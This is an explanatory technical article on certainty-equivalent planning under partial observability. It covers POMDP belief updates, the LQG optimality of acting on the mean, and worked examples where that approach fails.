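# Certainty-equivalent planning: acting on the mean of a belief, and when it fails

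## Deciding when the state of the world is hidden

Certainty-equivalent planning is a method for choosing actions when the planner cannot observe its situation exactly. The planner reduces its observations to a single estimate of the situation, usually an average, and acts as though that estimate were true. The resulting decisions are optimal for one family of problems in control engineering, but for other problems they can be arbitrarily worse than optimal. Distinguishing these cases requires a model of decisions with a hidden state. Control theorists and operations researchers developed the standard model in the 1960s and 1970s, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it in the 1990s.

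The state of a self-driving vehicle on a street is whatever about the present moment affects what happens next, here its position, speed and heading. An action is a command to the steering, throttle or brakes. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action; on a wet road, the same command can leave the vehicle in different places. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, high for progress and very low for mounting the pavement. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign flipped. An observation is what a sensor reports, here a position from a satellite receiver. Smartphones are typically accurate to within a radius of 4.9 metres under open sky, according to the US government's *GPS Accuracy* page, and are less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. A traffic lane is narrower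 than that, so one reading is not enough to tell which lane the vehicle is in.

If the vehicle could read off its state exactly at every step, its problem would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the vehicle got there. A policy for an MDP is then a rule that assigns an action to each state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write $R(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability of landing in $s'$. The optimal value $V(s)$ of being in state $s$ satisfies Bellman's equation:

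$$V(s)=\max_a\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big)$$

When the number of steps is fixed, a computer can solve this by starting at the last step and working backwards. With $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ steps, the calculation takes only on the order of $K^4$ operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*).

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is not directly visible. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,z)$, the probability of observing $z$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Every POMDP has an underlying MDP, called the full-information problem, in which the state is always visible. This problem is far easier to solve than the POMDP, and most methods that need little computation start from its solution.

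### The belief and its update

A planner in a POMDP usually keeps a belief, which is a probability $b(s)$ for each state $s$ given all past actions and observations. If it reacted only to its latest observation, a robot in a building would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, call "hardly a promising approach". The planner could instead remember every action and observation, but that record would grow without end.

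After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,z)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(z\mid b,a)}$$

The sum pushes the old belief through the transition function to predict the probability of each state before the sensor reports. The factor $O(s',a,z)$ then shifts probability toward the states that make the actual reading likely. The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$, so the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability of seeing $z$, which matters later for planning.

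Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that is now a stock example. A tiger sits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other, and the agent may listen before it opens one. Listening points to the correct door 85% of the time and does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and hears a growl from the left:

$$b'(\text{left})=\frac{0.85\times0.5}{0.85\times0.5+0.15\times0.5}=0.85$$

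A second growl from the left raises the belief to $0.7225/0.745$, or about 0.97. A growl from the right would have returned it to 0.5. The belief after the first growl equals the sensor's accuracy only because the agent started at 0.5. If it had started at 0.1, the same growl would have raised its belief to just 0.39.

The prediction step changes the belief when the state can move. Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a corridor of four squares in which the third is a goal that the robot recognises on arrival, while the other three look identical. A command to go east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west, and walls at either end stop it. If the robot is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4 and is told to go east, prediction alone gives the four squares probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. If the robot then does not see the goal, square 3 is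 ruled out, and rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

### Planning over beliefs

An agent can plan from its current belief without remembering the history behind it, provided it updates that belief with the true transition and observation functions. The past affects the future only through the current state, and the belief contains everything the history reveals about that state. The belief and an action are therefore enough to compute the expected reward, the probability of each observation and the belief that would follow it. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. For example, an agent that has heard one growl from each side holds the same belief, 0.5, as an agent that has never listened, and with equal time left it has no reason to act differently.

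It follows that a POMDP is itself an MDP, with beliefs in place of states. The planner always sees its own belief, so nothing in this new problem is hidden. The reward for an action becomes its average over the belief, $R_B(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. This looks odd at first, as if the agent could earn reward by believing that it is somewhere pleasant. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that a correctly computed belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so the average is the reward the agent should really expect. Writing $\tau(b,a,z)$ for the updated belief, Bellman's equation becomes, in the notation of Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008) in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*:

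$$V^*(b)=\max_a\Big(R_B(b,a)+\gamma\sum_z\Pr(z\mid b,a)\,V^*(\tau(b,a,z))\Big)$$

The first part is the expected immediate reward. The second is the value of the next belief, averaged over the observations that might arrive. An action can raise the second part by moving the world to a better state or by leaving the planner better informed. The equation doesn't separate these two effects, and in general every action has some of both.

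In the tiger problem, the immediate reward and the expected value of the next belief can favour different actions. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. After any opening, the tiger moves behind a random door. Suppose the agent has heard two growls from the left, so it believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is there, and it has two decisions left with no discounting. Opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of about 6.7. The agent then has one decision left and even odds on where the tiger is, so its best action is to listen for −1, making the total 5.7. If the agent listens first instead, a third growl agrees with the others with probability 0.83, and opening the right-hand door is then worth 9.4. With probability 0.17 the growl disagrees, and the agent's best last action is to listen again. The expected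 value of the next belief is therefore about 7.6. Including the −1 for the first listen, the total is 6.6, so listening first is better despite its much lower immediate reward.

For a version of the tiger problem that repeats indefinitely with discounted rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal rule for an agent that starts at even odds. The agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other, then opens the door with fewer growls. When they cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

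If a plan specifies in advance what to do after each possible observation, its expected return is the average of its returns from each state, weighted by the belief. The graph of this return against the belief is a straight line when there are two states and a flat plane when there are more. The optimal value at each belief is the height of the highest line or plane there, so the optimal value is a convex function of the belief. It is typically lower in the middle, where the planner is unsure, than towards the corners, where the planner is closer to knowing the state.

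### Why exact solutions cost so much

An MDP with ten states needs ten values at each step, one per state. When the state is hidden, each belief needs a value, and the beliefs over ten states form a continuous nine-dimensional space. Rounding the probabilities makes the number of beliefs finite, but it can still be very large. If every probability has to be a multiple of one tenth, there are 92,378 beliefs over ten states and more than 40 trillion over a hundred. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

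An alternative to the grid is to enumerate plans. A plan is a tree with an action at the root and a branch for each observation. MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the number of trees as about $|A|^{|Z|^H}$ for $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ observations and $H$ steps. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so it has 14 million four-step plans and about $10^{30}$ six-step plans. Most of these plans are not the best choice at any belief, and exact algorithms save a lot of computation by discarding them early. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues found in 1998 that their algorithm became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations.

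Better programming will not remove the difficulty in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size and no limit on time. Computer scientists expect such problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. Unlimited computation beforehand probably does not help either, because choosing the optimal action at each step would still take too much time or memory. The PSPACE-completeness result applies when each step of the horizon counts towards the problem's size, as Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*. With no horizon, computing the exact value is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP.

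Even a nearly optimal policy can be hard to find. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the optimum on every POMDP, unless certain complexity classes that most researchers think are distinct turn out to be equal.

These are worst cases, though, and real problems often have structure that a planner can exploit. Dobson and colleagues study POMDPs in which a decoder can identify the true state from the latest observation alone, with at least some fixed probability for every state. They prove that near-optimal planning in these POMDPs takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For other problems, people use approximations. Some reduce the search over beliefs, while the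 QMDP rule scores actions as if all uncertainty would disappear after the next action. The certainty-equivalent policy goes further and applies the full-information solution to a single estimate of the state.

### Mean, mode and variance

The two common choices for that estimate are the mean and the mode of the belief. The mean is the average of the states weighted by their probabilities, $\bar s=\sum_s b(s)\,s$, with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous. It has the smallest expected squared error of any single guess. The mode is the state with the highest probability. For a Gaussian belief, the mean and the mode are the same. The variance, $\sum_s b(s)(s-\bar s)^2$, measures how widely the belief spreads around the mean. When the state consists of several numbers, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces the single variance.

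The mean and mode of a belief can also be far apart. In the corridor example, the robot's belief gives squares 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The mean position is 2.8, with a variance of 1.26, while squares 2 and 4 tie for the mode. The square nearest the mean is square 3, the only one with zero probability.

The mode can be found for any states that can be told apart. The mean requires states that can be added together and multiplied by fractions, and the variance also requires a way to measure distance from the mean. Position and speed meet these requirements, but "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" do not, even if they are coded as 1 and 0. If the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, the mean of the code is also 0.85, which only restates the belief and is not a state for which the full-information solution specifies an action. Averaging can also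 fail when the states are numbers, as with compass headings. The ordinary average of 359° and 1° is 180°, so a vehicle that is sure it points roughly north would act as if it pointed south.

In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give a general treatment that allows any rule for estimating the state from the history and requires only a distance between states. They judge the rule by the expected distance between its estimate and the true state. When the states are plain labels, the distance can be 0 if the estimate is right and 1 if it is wrong. The expected distance is then the probability of a wrong guess, and the mode minimizes it.

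## What certainty-equivalent planning does, step by step

A certainty-equivalent planner does most of its work before it acts. It solves the full-information problem and stores the best action for each state as a policy $\pi$. After that it repeats a short cycle. It updates its belief using the latest action and observation, computes the mean of the belief, looks up the action that $\pi$ prescribes for that mean, and carries it out. The next observation starts the cycle again. If $h_t$ is the history of actions and observations up to time $t$, the rule is

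$$a_t=\pi_t\big(\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid h_t]\big)$$

The subscript on $\pi$ matters only when the best action depends on how many steps remain.

Suppose a pilot is trying to keep a boat on the centre line of a channel. At each step the pilot shifts the boat sideways by a chosen distance, and then a current pushes it sideways by a random distance with mean zero and a variance of 2 square metres. The penalty for each step is the square of the boat's offset plus the square of the shift. If the pilot could see the offset exactly, the best policy on a long voyage would be to cancel about 62% of it at every step. But the pilot has only a position sensor, whose error has a variance of 4 square metres.

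Suppose the pilot's belief before the next reading is Gaussian, with a mean of 1 metre to the right of the line and a variance of 4. The sensor reads 3 metres. The prediction and the sensor are equally reliable, so the updated mean is halfway between them, at 2 metres, and the variance falls to 2. Under the policy, the pilot then shifts 1.24 metres to the left. That moves the mean to 0.76 metres, and the current raises the variance back to 4. If the next reading is 0.4 metres to the left, the mean becomes 0.18 metres and the next shift is 0.11 metres.

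The pilot updates the belief correctly throughout. The belief's variance determines how far each reading moves the mean, but it has no effect on the action once the mean is fixed. With a mean of 2 metres, the shift would be 1.24 metres whether the variance was 0.01 or 100. Ignoring the variance does no harm for the boat, because its problem is linear, quadratic and Gaussian, but in other problems it can lead to much worse actions.

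Poor actions don't corrupt the belief. As Bozkurt and colleagues note, the probabilities of the states given a particular history are the same whatever policy produced that history. A different policy may still produce more informative histories.

### A prize in one of three boxes

A small game shows how badly the method can fail. Three boxes are numbered −1, 0 and +1, and one of them holds a prize. The planner has ruled out box 0 and assigns probability one half to each of the other two. Opening the right box gives a reward of 10, opening a wrong one gives −20, and leaving gives 0. Any of these ends the game. Waiting gives −0.5 and changes nothing, while looking gives −1 and reveals where the prize is. Rewards are not discounted.

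In the full-information problem, the planner can see which box holds the prize. The best policy is to open that box immediately, which gives a total reward of 10. Waiting first would reduce the total to 9.5, and looking first would reduce it to 9.

The mean of the belief is $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(+1)=0$. The mean-state planner therefore opens box 0, expecting to receive 10, but it receives −20 whether the state is −1 or +1, which is worse than leaving.

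Box 0 is the best guess by the usual standard for estimates, because its expected squared distance from the prize is 1, compared with 2 for either of the other boxes. But in this game, a box next to the prize is as bad as one two places away.

### Choosing the estimate

The estimate need not be the mean, since Bozkurt and colleagues' definition allows any estimation rule. Whatever the rule, the planner applies $\pi$ to the estimate as if it had no error.

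One common choice of point estimate is the mode of the belief. Platt, Tedrake and colleagues call this the "most-likely state" approximation in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*. In the box game the two modes are −1 and +1, so a planner that used either would at least open a box that might hold the prize.

The mode can mislead too. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to one position at one end of a building and 0.1 to each of eight positions at the other end. The mode is the position at the first end, although the robot is at the other end with probability 0.8.

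Some planners don't compute a belief. If a sensor's error never exceeds a known distance, the planner can use the latest reading as its estimate. Bozkurt and colleagues also consider a controller that receives reports from a remote sensor. The sensor transmits the state only when it differs from the controller's prediction by more than a distance $r$. When no report arrives, the controller acts on its prediction, which must be within $r$ of the true state.

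In other applications, engineers want the mean, but it is hard to compute. The Kalman filter is the standard way to track the mean and variance of a belief in a linear system, and its mean is exact when the noise is Gaussian. For other kinds of noise, the most common approach is to use the Kalman filter's estimate anyway, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control* (2015). When the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, the resulting controller is still the best of those whose actions are linear functions of the history.

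### Keeping or removing future shocks

In the full-information problem, the outcomes of actions are still uncertain. Many control engineers remove this uncertainty too, by replacing each future shock with a typical value, usually its mean. They then solve the resulting deterministic problem.

Haimovich, Pérez and Goodwin define both versions in *On Optimality and Certainty Equivalence in Output Feedback Control*. They call the deterministic one certainty equivalent control. The version that keeps the shocks random is partially stochastic certainty equivalent control, a name associated with the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. Mahajan (2025), in *Sub-optimality bounds for Certainty Equivalence in POMDPs*, traces the two versions to two readings of the same classical result. Both versions give the same action in an LQG problem, which has linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise,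 so researchers could extend either reading to other problems, where the actions may differ.

They can differ even when the planner knows the current state exactly. Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a ledge at a cost of 1 or by a detour at a cost of 3. On the ledge, a gust blows the robot towards the drop with probability 0.1 or, with equal force, towards the wall with probability 0.1. Otherwise the air is still. A gust towards the drop makes the robot fall, which adds 50 to the cost. The mean gust is zero, so a planner that replaces the gust with its mean calculates a cost of 1 for the ledge and takes it. A planner that averages the cost over the possible gusts calculates an expected cost of $1+0.1\times50=6$ for the ledge and takes the detour.

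Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the fully deterministic version "somewhat flawed". He describes a compromise that keeps the shock in the current step random and fixes only the later ones. He and Castañón first proposed and tested this approach. It would keep the robot off the ledge if the gust came in the current step, but not if the dangerous part of the route came later.

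Frequent replanning makes the deterministic version more useful than the ledge example suggests. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 8* (2015) describes a procedure in which the planner solves the deterministic problem from its current estimate, carries out only the first action, and solves the problem again at the next step. If a shock pushes the system off course, the next plan starts from the new estimate, though this is of little use once a robot has fallen off the ledge. Platt and colleagues cite FF-Replan, a program that replanned in this way on problems with visible states and won a planning competition in 2006. They add that such a planner cannot hedge against unlikely outcomes with very high or very low payoffs.

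Unless otherwise stated, $\pi$ below is the solution of the full-information problem with its shocks left random, as in Bozkurt and colleagues' definition.

### Averaging the states or the actions

van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, define the method differently. They imagine a decision-maker who knows everything that is uncertain, including future shocks, and work out the best action in each possible case. Their certainty-equivalent action is the average of these actions, weighted by the probability of each case given the observations. When the current state is the only unknown that affects the choice, the action is $\mathbb{E}[\pi(s)\mid h]$, whereas a mean-state planner uses $\pi(\mathbb{E}[s\mid h])$.

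If $\pi$ is linear, the two are equal. Otherwise they can differ, for example when the boat can shift by at most 1 metre. Suppose the pilot has one shift remaining, there is no current, and the cost is the square of the final offset. The full-information policy cancels as much of the offset as the limit allows. The pilot believes that the boat is equally likely to be on the line or 4 metres to the right of it. The mean is 2 metres, so the mean-state planner shifts the boat by the full 1 metre. The full-information actions for the two positions are shifts of 0 and 1 metre, which average 0.5 metres. The expected cost is 5 for the full shift and 6.25 for the half shift, so averaging the states is better here.

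In the next case, averaging the actions is better than acting on the mean. A farmer must order seed for a square field whose side is equally likely to be 100 or 300 metres, and the loss is the square of the error in hectares. With full information, the farmer would order seed for either 1 or 9 hectares, which average to 5. If the farmer instead acts on the mean side of 200 metres, the order is for 4 hectares. The expected loss is 16 for the 5-hectare order and 17 for the 4-hectare order.

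If the farmer had described the field by its area instead, the mean state would have been 5 hectares, and the mean-state planner would have ordered the right amount. A mean-state planner's action can therefore depend on which variable the modeller uses to describe the state, even though the underlying problem is the same. Van de Water and Willems object to earlier definitions for this reason, and give an example in which one random quantity is the square of another. Their own definition avoids this because the best action in each case is the same whichever variables the modeller uses.

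But their definition needs actions that can be averaged. In the box game, the best actions are "open box −1" and "open box +1". If the box numbers also represent the actions, the average is "open box 0", so this version loses 20 too.

### When the mean is not a state

The mean often falls between the states for which the planner has computed an action. The simplest remedy is to round the mean to the nearest state. Suppose the belief in the box game puts probability $p$ on box +1 and $1-p$ on box −1, so the mean is $2p-1$. With rounding, the planner opens box 0 whenever $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and is sure to lose 20. At $p=0.8$ the mean is 0.6, which rounds to 1, and opening box +1 has an expected payoff of 4.

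Another remedy is interpolation. When states are continuous, a planner can compute values at a limited number of grid points and estimate the value at any other point from nearby grid points. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces* describes methods that use the value at the nearest grid point or a weighted average of the values at several nearby ones.

Interpolation and rounding can lead to different behaviour. At $p=0.65$ the mean in the box game is 0.3, which rounds to box 0, so a planner that rounds opens box 0. A planner that interpolates the value of each action gives box 0 a weight of 0.7 and box +1 a weight of 0.3. Opening box 0 then scores $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$. Waiting scores 9.5 wherever the prize is, because in the full-information problem the planner can still open the right box afterwards. The planner therefore waits. Waiting gives it no new information,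 so its belief doesn't change and it keeps waiting, losing 0.5 at every step.

Sometimes the full-information solution is a formula that also works for values between possible states. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives an example in which many senders share a communication channel and a packet gets through only if no other sender transmits at the same time. If $n$ packets are waiting, the best probability of transmitting each one is $1/n$. The senders don't know $n$, but they can estimate it from past successes, collisions and idle periods. An estimate of 4.6 packets gives a usable transmission probability of about 0.22, even though 4.6 is not a possible state.

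If there are too many states to solve even the full-information problem in practice, the planner can divide them into cells and choose one representative state from each. It solves the smaller problem and then acts on the representative of the cell that contains its estimate. This adds some error. Suppose the estimate is within a distance $r$ of the true state, and every state is within a distance $D$ of its cell's representative. Then, by Bozkurt and colleagues' argument, the representative the planner uses is within $r+2D$ of the true state's representative.

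None of these remedies works when the states are labels, such as two possible diseases, because labels have no mean. The planner can instead use the mode, or it can average numerical actions, such as drug doses. If one disease requires 10 milligrams and the other 30, and the two are equally likely, the average dose is 20 milligrams, which may suit neither disease.

### Reusing one solution for every belief

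Certainty-equivalent planning is attractive mainly because one full-information solution serves for every belief. With 1,000 states, if the best action doesn't depend on the time remaining, a table of 1,000 actions is enough, whereas an exact planner needs a rule for every possible belief. The certainty-equivalent planner still has to maintain an estimate, but that is much easier than planning. For 1,000 states, the prediction step of an exact belief update takes at most about a million multiplications.

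Computing $\pi$ does not involve the observation function, so an engineer who fits a better sensor to the boat has to change the belief update but can keep the same steering policy.

This simplicity has made the method popular. Haimovich and colleagues report that the deterministic version is widely used in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly optimises its actions over a limited future horizon. Researchers also use controllers that act only on the mean state as parts of more elaborate systems. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses one such controller as a baseline and adds a safety filter to it to form another.

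## When planning on the mean is exactly right

The boat's pilot could ignore the variance of the belief without loss because the penalties were quadratic, the boat's position responded linearly to each shift, and no shift made the next reading more or less informative. An early version of this result concerned demand for paint, where the last condition holds automatically.

### The paint factory

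In the early 1950s Herbert Simon, Charles Holt and Franco Modigliani, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, worked out monthly production rules for a paint factory in Pittsburgh. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* traces the certainty-equivalence theorem to this project, which the US military funded. The factory made hundreds of types of paint, and its managers had to set production before they knew demand. An exact solution required the whole probability distribution of future demand, and the factory did not have the data to estimate it.

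The team avoided the problem by approximating the factory's costs with a quadratic function. The actual cost curve is roughly U-shaped, because too much stock costs money to store and too little leads to back orders and unplanned machine setups. Simon proved in 1956 that with a quadratic cost, a planner can find the best action for the first month by replacing every uncertain future quantity with its expected value. A manager could then do the monthly calculation in five minutes. When the team compared its rule with six years of the factory's actual performance, it estimated that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5%. That figure compares the rule with the managers' judgment, so it doesn't show how much more the quadratic rule would cost than an exact solution.

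Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) also limited the claim to the first period's action. The planner solves the problem again each period with new expectations, so the later actions in each plan are provisional, as Theil later explained in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. A factory that fixed its March output in January would ignore February's sales. Theil credited the theorem to Simon and the generalisation to himself, but according to the course notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024), Theil had published a similar result in 1954, before Simon introduced the term.

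QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* presents the result as two separate calculations. The planner first finds the best action as if it knew the future values of the outside variables, then replaces those values with its best forecasts. The optimisation depends on the costs and on how actions change the system, while the forecasts depend only on how the outside variables evolve. If demand for paint starts to follow a new seasonal pattern, the factory must change its forecasts but not the rule that turns forecasts into production.

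In this model, production neither changes the demand for paint nor reveals anything about it. A planner with a hidden state can't assume this, because its actions may affect what its sensors measure later. But when only one decision is left, there is no later decision that could use those measurements.

### One decision

Suppose a planner's belief about the state $x$ has mean $m$ and variance $P$. It chooses an action $u$, an independent shock $w$ with mean zero and variance $W$ arrives, and the next state is $x+u+w$. The cost is the square of that state plus $ru^2$, where $r>0$ is the price of acting. The expected square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

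$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+u+w)^2+ru^2\big]=(m+u)^2+ru^2+P+W$$

The action moves the mean of the next state but leaves its variance alone. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $2(m+u)+2ru=0$, and therefore

$$u=-\frac{m}{1+r}$$

The variance $P$ only adds a constant to the cost. If the planner knew $x$, the same calculation would give $u=-x/(1+r)$, so the best action under uncertainty is given by the same formula with the mean in place of $x$.

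Suppose a pilot has one shift remaining, a mean offset of 2 metres, a belief variance of 2, a current with variance 2 and $r=1$. The best shift is 1 metre to the left, and the expected cost is $2+2+2=6$. A pilot who treated the mean as the true offset would choose the same shift but expect a cost of 4.

The derivation relies on the cost being quadratic, but the belief doesn't have to be Gaussian. The pilot should shift by the same amount if the boat is equally likely to be on the line or 4 metres to the right of it. The derivative of the cost, $2(x+u)+2ru$, is linear in $x$, so its average depends only on the mean of $x$. If the cost were the plain distance $|x+u|$, each possible position would push the action left or right with equal force however far away it was, so the planner should act on the median of its belief instead of the mean.

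### Many decisions

With more than one decision, the planner works backwards from the end. Let the state follow $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t$, with a cost of $qx_t^2+ru_t^2$ at each step and a quadratic cost on the final state. Suppose that from time $t+1$ onwards, the lowest expected cost is $S_{t+1}\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2]$ plus terms that $u_t$ can't affect. Completing the square, as in the one-step problem, gives

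$$u_t=-K_tm_t,\qquad K_t=\frac{abS_{t+1}}{r+b^2S_{t+1}}$$

$$S_t=q+a^2S_{t+1}-K_t^2\,(r+b^2S_{t+1})$$

The gain $K_t$ sets how strongly the action responds to the estimated state. The equation for $S_t$ is called the Riccati recursion. When the state consists of several numbers, matrices replace $a$, $b$, $q$ and $r$, and the recursion keeps the same form. Neither formula contains the variance of the belief, of the shocks or of the sensor error.

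For the boat, $a=b=q=r=1$. With a weight of 1 on the square of the final offset, the last shift should cancel a fraction 0.5 of the estimated offset, the one before it 0.6, and the one before that about 0.615. For earlier shifts, the gain settles at 0.618, the 62% that the pilot used on a long voyage.

The calculation leaves one term that a planner with full information would not have to pay:

$$K_t^2\,(r+b^2S_{t+1})\,P_t$$

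With full information, the planner would choose the action $-K_tx_t$. It uses $-K_tm_t$ instead, which differs by $K_t(x_t-m_t)$, and the term is the expected penalty for that difference. On the boat's long voyage, the factor multiplying $P_t$ is exactly 1, so a variance of 2 square metres after each reading adds 2 to the average cost per step, raising it from 3.24 to 5.24.

An action taken now can't change $P_t$, but it might change the variances at later times. If a larger shift could shrink them, the pilot would have a reason to depart from $-K_tm_t$. The Kalman filter rules this out for the boat. Let $N$ be the variance of the sensor's error. The filter first predicts the variance before the next reading, $P^-_{t+1}$, and then reduces it to allow for the reading:

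$$P^-_{t+1}=a^2P_t+W,\qquad P_{t+1}=\frac{P^-_{t+1}\,N}{P^-_{t+1}+N}$$

Neither equation contains an action or a reading. A shift of known size moves the belief without changing its width. The pilot could therefore calculate every future variance before leaving harbour. These variances add the same amount to the cost of every policy, so they don't affect the choice of action. That completes the backward step, and repeating it proves that the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal for the LQG problem.

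QuantEcon ran a numerical check on a similar system with a visible state, $a=0.9$ and a discount factor of 0.95. As the standard deviation of the shocks rose from 0 to 3, the gain stayed at about 0.52. The constant part of the expected cost grew with the variance of the shocks, from zero to about 250.

The Gaussian assumption makes the mean easy to compute, but it isn't needed for acting on the mean to be optimal. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that separating estimation from control still works when the system and the measurements are linear but the noise isn't Gaussian. The pilot knows all the past shifts and can subtract their combined effect from each reading. This leaves the readings that a drifting, unsteered boat would have produced, and steering can't affect the estimation error that results from them. The variance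 may now depend on the sensor's readings, but it still doesn't depend on the shifts. The pilot does need the exact mean of the belief, which a Kalman filter no longer provides.

Limits on the actions are a more serious problem. With a single quadratic decision, planning on the mean is still optimal, because the permitted action with the lowest cost at the mean also has the lowest expected cost. Suppose instead that the pilot has two shifts left, each limited to 1 metre, and will learn the exact offset between them. There is no current. The total cost is the square of the first shift plus the square of the final offset. The boat is on the line with probability 0.75 and 4 metres to the right of it with probability 0.25, so the mean offset is 1 metre.

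If the offset were certainly 1 metre, the pilot would wait and correct it with the free shift. The mean-state planner therefore does nothing at first, which gives an expected cost of 2.25. Moving 0.6 metres to the left immediately lowers the expected cost to 1.8. With the limit, the future cost is zero within 1 metre of the line and rises beyond that, so its average depends on more than the mean offset.

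### Separation, certainty equivalence and the dual effect

*Separation* and *certainty equivalence* are easy to confuse because both hold in the LQG problem. Separation means that some optimal policy depends on the history only through the mean of the belief. Certainty equivalence is stronger because it also requires the optimal policy to apply the same function to that mean as a planner with full information would apply to the state. In the LQG problem, this means using the same gain.

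An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state and how uncertain the planner will be later. The name comes from the dual control theory that A. A. Feldbaum developed around 1960. The absence of a dual effect, also called *neutrality*, is a property of the information, not of the policy.

A small change to the boat's penalties shows that separation does not imply certainty equivalence. Suppose the pilot can shift the boat one more time without penalty and there is no current. The penalty for the final offset is 3 per metre if the boat ends up to the right of the line, near some rocks, and 1 per metre if it ends up to the left. The belief is Gaussian and its variance after a reading is always 2. The best shift leaves a 25% chance of ending up on the right, which means aiming 0.95 metres to the left of the line. The pilot needs only the mean to compute this shift, because the variance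 never changes, so separation holds. But with full information the pilot would aim at the line, so certainty equivalence fails even though steering has no effect on the pilot's uncertainty.

### Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem

In problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the dual effect is the remaining obstacle to certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) formalized this in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*. They allowed the measurement to be any function of the state and the sensor noise, including a nonlinear one, and assumed that the shocks have mean zero, are uncorrelated over time and are independent of the sensor noise. Their theorem stated that, under these conditions, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of the cost weights if and only if past actions do not affect the covariance of the updated belief.

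The "if" part follows from the backward calculation. The variances add separate terms to the cost, and if no action can change those terms, the rest is the problem a planner with full information would solve. This covers some problems with very crude sensors. Suppose the pilot sees the boat's offset exactly, but the current now persists from one step to the next, and a second sensor reports only whether the current is running left or right. That sensor is nonlinear, so the Kalman filter doesn't apply. But steering doesn't affect the current or what the pilot can learn about it, so acting on the means of the offset and the current is optimal. Likewise, the paint factory's decisions didn't affect demand or what it could learn about demand.

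If the left-or-right sensor measured the boat's offset instead, steering would affect how much the pilot learns from it. Far to the right of the line, the sensor would read "right" at every step, and the pilot would learn almost nothing. Near the line, a reading would rule out roughly half the possible positions.

The "only if" part of the theorem is wrong. Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that if certainty equivalence holds for all cost weights, the certainty-equivalent action must minimise the future-variance terms for every weight $r$ on the current action. Because that action changes with $r$ but the variance terms do not, they concluded that the variance terms must be the same for every action. Derpich and Yüksel found the gap in this argument nearly fifty years later. When the mean of the belief is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every $r$, so the variance terms can depend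 on the action as long as they are lowest at zero.

The counterexample has one state variable, runs for three steps and follows $x_{k+1}=Fx_k+Gu_k+v_k$. The initial state and the shocks $v_k$ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. At odd times the sensor always reads 0, which gives no information about the state, and at even times it shows only the state's sign. At time 1 the mean of the planner's belief about the state is zero, so the certainty-equivalent action is to do nothing.

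Doing nothing also makes the reading at time 2 as informative as possible. With $F=G=1$ and no action, the state at time 2 has mean zero and variance 2, and learning its sign lowers the variance to about 0.73. If the planner instead pushes the state 1.41 units to one side, the sign is easier to guess in advance and therefore less informative, and the expected variance after the reading is about 1.12. So the action affects later uncertainty, yet acting on the mean is optimal for every choice of cost weights.

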